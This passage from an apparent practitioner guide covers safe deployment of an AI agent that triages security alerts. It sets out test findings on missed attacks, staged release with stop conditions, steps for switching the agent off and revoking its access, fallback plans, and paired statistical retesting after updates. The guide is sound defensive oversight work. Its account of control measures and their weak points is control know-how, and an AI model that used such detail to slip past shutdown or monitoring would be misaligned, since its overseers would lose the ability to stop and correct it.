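| Records | In 6 of 20 cases, a reviewer wrongly believed that no data was missing | The connector software, not the model, marks each search as complete or incomplete |
| Closures | 28 of 100 lacked an adequate search | The software keeps an alert open until every required search has finished |
| Connector faults | The agent closed 40% of attacks when a quiet fault hid the evidence | The software blocks closure when a count check or marker event fails |
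| Unfamiliar cases | The agent missed 30% of attacks that used a held-out technique | Alerts of untested types or about administrators go to analysts, whatever the verdict |

Connector faults also affect the decision to let the agent make recommendations. If quiet faults hide decisive evidence on 2% of attack alerts, the overall miss rate rises to about 6.7% and its upper bound to about 9.6%, just under the 10% limit.

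The agent's miss rate is the main obstacle to letting it close alerts. Closing an alert only when three runs agree might lower the rate enough. To confirm this, the team would have to test the rule on about 210 new attack cases and find no more than two misses. The cases would have to be new because engineers have already studied the misses in the old ones.

A perfect test score on one type of alert doesn't show that the agent can safely close alerts of that type. Suppose 40 of the test attacks were password spraying and the agent caught them all. The 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate for password spraying would still be about 7%. If the team picked this type after seeing the results, the score probably also understates the true miss rate.

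### Staged release and stop conditions

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. In July 2026, the directorate added that people should continue to approve high-impact or sensitive actions. For the example agent, the stages could be:

1. The agent recommends verdicts on tested alert types.
2. It closes one alert type, and analysts review a random tenth of its closures.
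3. It closes all tested types, with a smaller sample under review.
4. It requests session revocations, and an analyst approves each one.

The agent should move to the next stage when it meets that stage's pass marks, however many weeks that takes. Before each stage, the team also writes down what will end it and names someone on every shift who can stop the agent without asking permission.

| Stop condition | Response |
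|---|---|
| One action on an account outside the alert | Stop all actions |
| One closure without a decision record | Stop closures |
| Fewer than 15 or more than 47 escalations in a day | Pause closures and check the connectors |
| Six or more missed attacks in four weeks | Return to recommending only |

The limits on daily escalations allow for chance variation. If alerts were independent, the daily count would almost never differ from the usual 31 by more than 16. A password-spraying campaign can push the count above the upper limit without any fault, so the response is a pause and a check.

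"One missed attack" would be a poor stop condition, because even an agent that meets the 3% miss-rate limit may miss two or three of the 80 attacks in four weeks. It would miss six or more in about 4% of four-week periods. An agent with a 6% miss rate would miss that many in only about a third of them, and the team might not learn of every miss. Regular staged attacks therefore give an earlier warning.

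### Switching the agent off and working without it

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, an Australian government standard, calls for ways to halt an agent quickly and restore the last known safe state, such as kill switches and rollback. In a SOC, stopping the agent's program may not be enough, because requests it has already sent can still run. The person who stops it needs to:

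1. disable the agent's service account and cancel its access tokens, from a system the agent can't reach;
2. cancel any actions still waiting in a queue;
3. return unfinished alerts to the analysts;
4. use the decision records to find and reopen closures made since the fault began.

The team should rehearse switching the agent off before release and again whenever the agent gains a power. During the rehearsal, someone switches the agent off while it works on a batch of test alerts. The team then checks the identity service's and SIEM's own logs to see when the agent's last request arrived. If its access token stays valid for an hour after someone disables the account, the agent can keep acting for that hour. Reopening the alerts the agent closed takes longer. Two days of the example agent's work would be about 510 alerts, or almost 130 hours of review at 15 minutes each.

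The fallback plan has to cover new alerts too, since analysts working without the agent can't investigate all 286 a day. It should state which alerts they take first (such as those about administrators), which ones simple playbooks can close, and which ones wait. Analysts also need practice working without the agent. By the last two weeks of Banstola, Irving and colleagues' study, one analyst said of the agent, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." A regular shift without it keeps analysts' skills in use and shows whether the plan works.

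### Retesting after a change

A passed test applies only to the version the team tested. A change to the model, the prompt, a connector, the log format or the detection rules can alter the results, and each kind of change calls for different tests.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, including a supplier's update | All of them |
| Prompt | Repeated runs on all cases, required searches, unfamiliar cases, hostile text |
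| Connector | Connector faults, search statuses in the records, comparison with outside logs |
| Log format | Searches for the decisive record in each case, time zones, renamed fields |
| Detection rules | Unfamiliar alert types, needless escalations, the confidence threshold, a short shadow trial |

When the log format changes, the frozen test cases still contain the old format. The team has to convert them or collect new ones. Otherwise, the agent will pass a test on data it no longer receives. New detection rules change the mix of alerts, so the old escalation rate may no longer predict the analysts' workload.

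The most efficient way to check an update is a paired comparison, in which the team runs the old and new versions on the same cases. Suppose the team has 200 attack cases. To reduce the effect of chance, it runs each version five times per case and counts a case as missed if that version closes it in at least three runs.

| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 178 | 10 |
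| Old version misses | 2 | 10 |

The old version missed 12 attacks (6%) and the new one missed 20 (10%). If these results came from two separate sets of 200 attacks, a difference that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time, and the team might dismiss it.

Pairing removes the 188 cases on which the versions agree and leaves 12 that changed, ten for the worse and two for the better. If the update made no real difference, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, is

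2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² ≈ 3.9%

where 1, 12 and 66 are the numbers of ways to get zero, one and two heads in 12 tosses. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. The team therefore has fairly good evidence that the update made the agent worse, and should keep the old version while engineers examine the ten new misses. If most of them involve mailbox searches, for example, the fault probably lies there.

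An update can be unsafe even if as many cases improve as get worse. If ten got worse and ten got better, the miss rate would be unchanged, but the agent would miss ten attacks it used to catch, perhaps all of one kind. The test can also fail to detect real harm when few cases change. Even if an update had no real effect, four changed cases would all go the same way one time in eight, so four changes for the worse would not be strong evidence of harm. The new version therefore has to meet the original pass marks as well, and the team should run the same comparison on harmless alerts to see whether needless escalations have increased.
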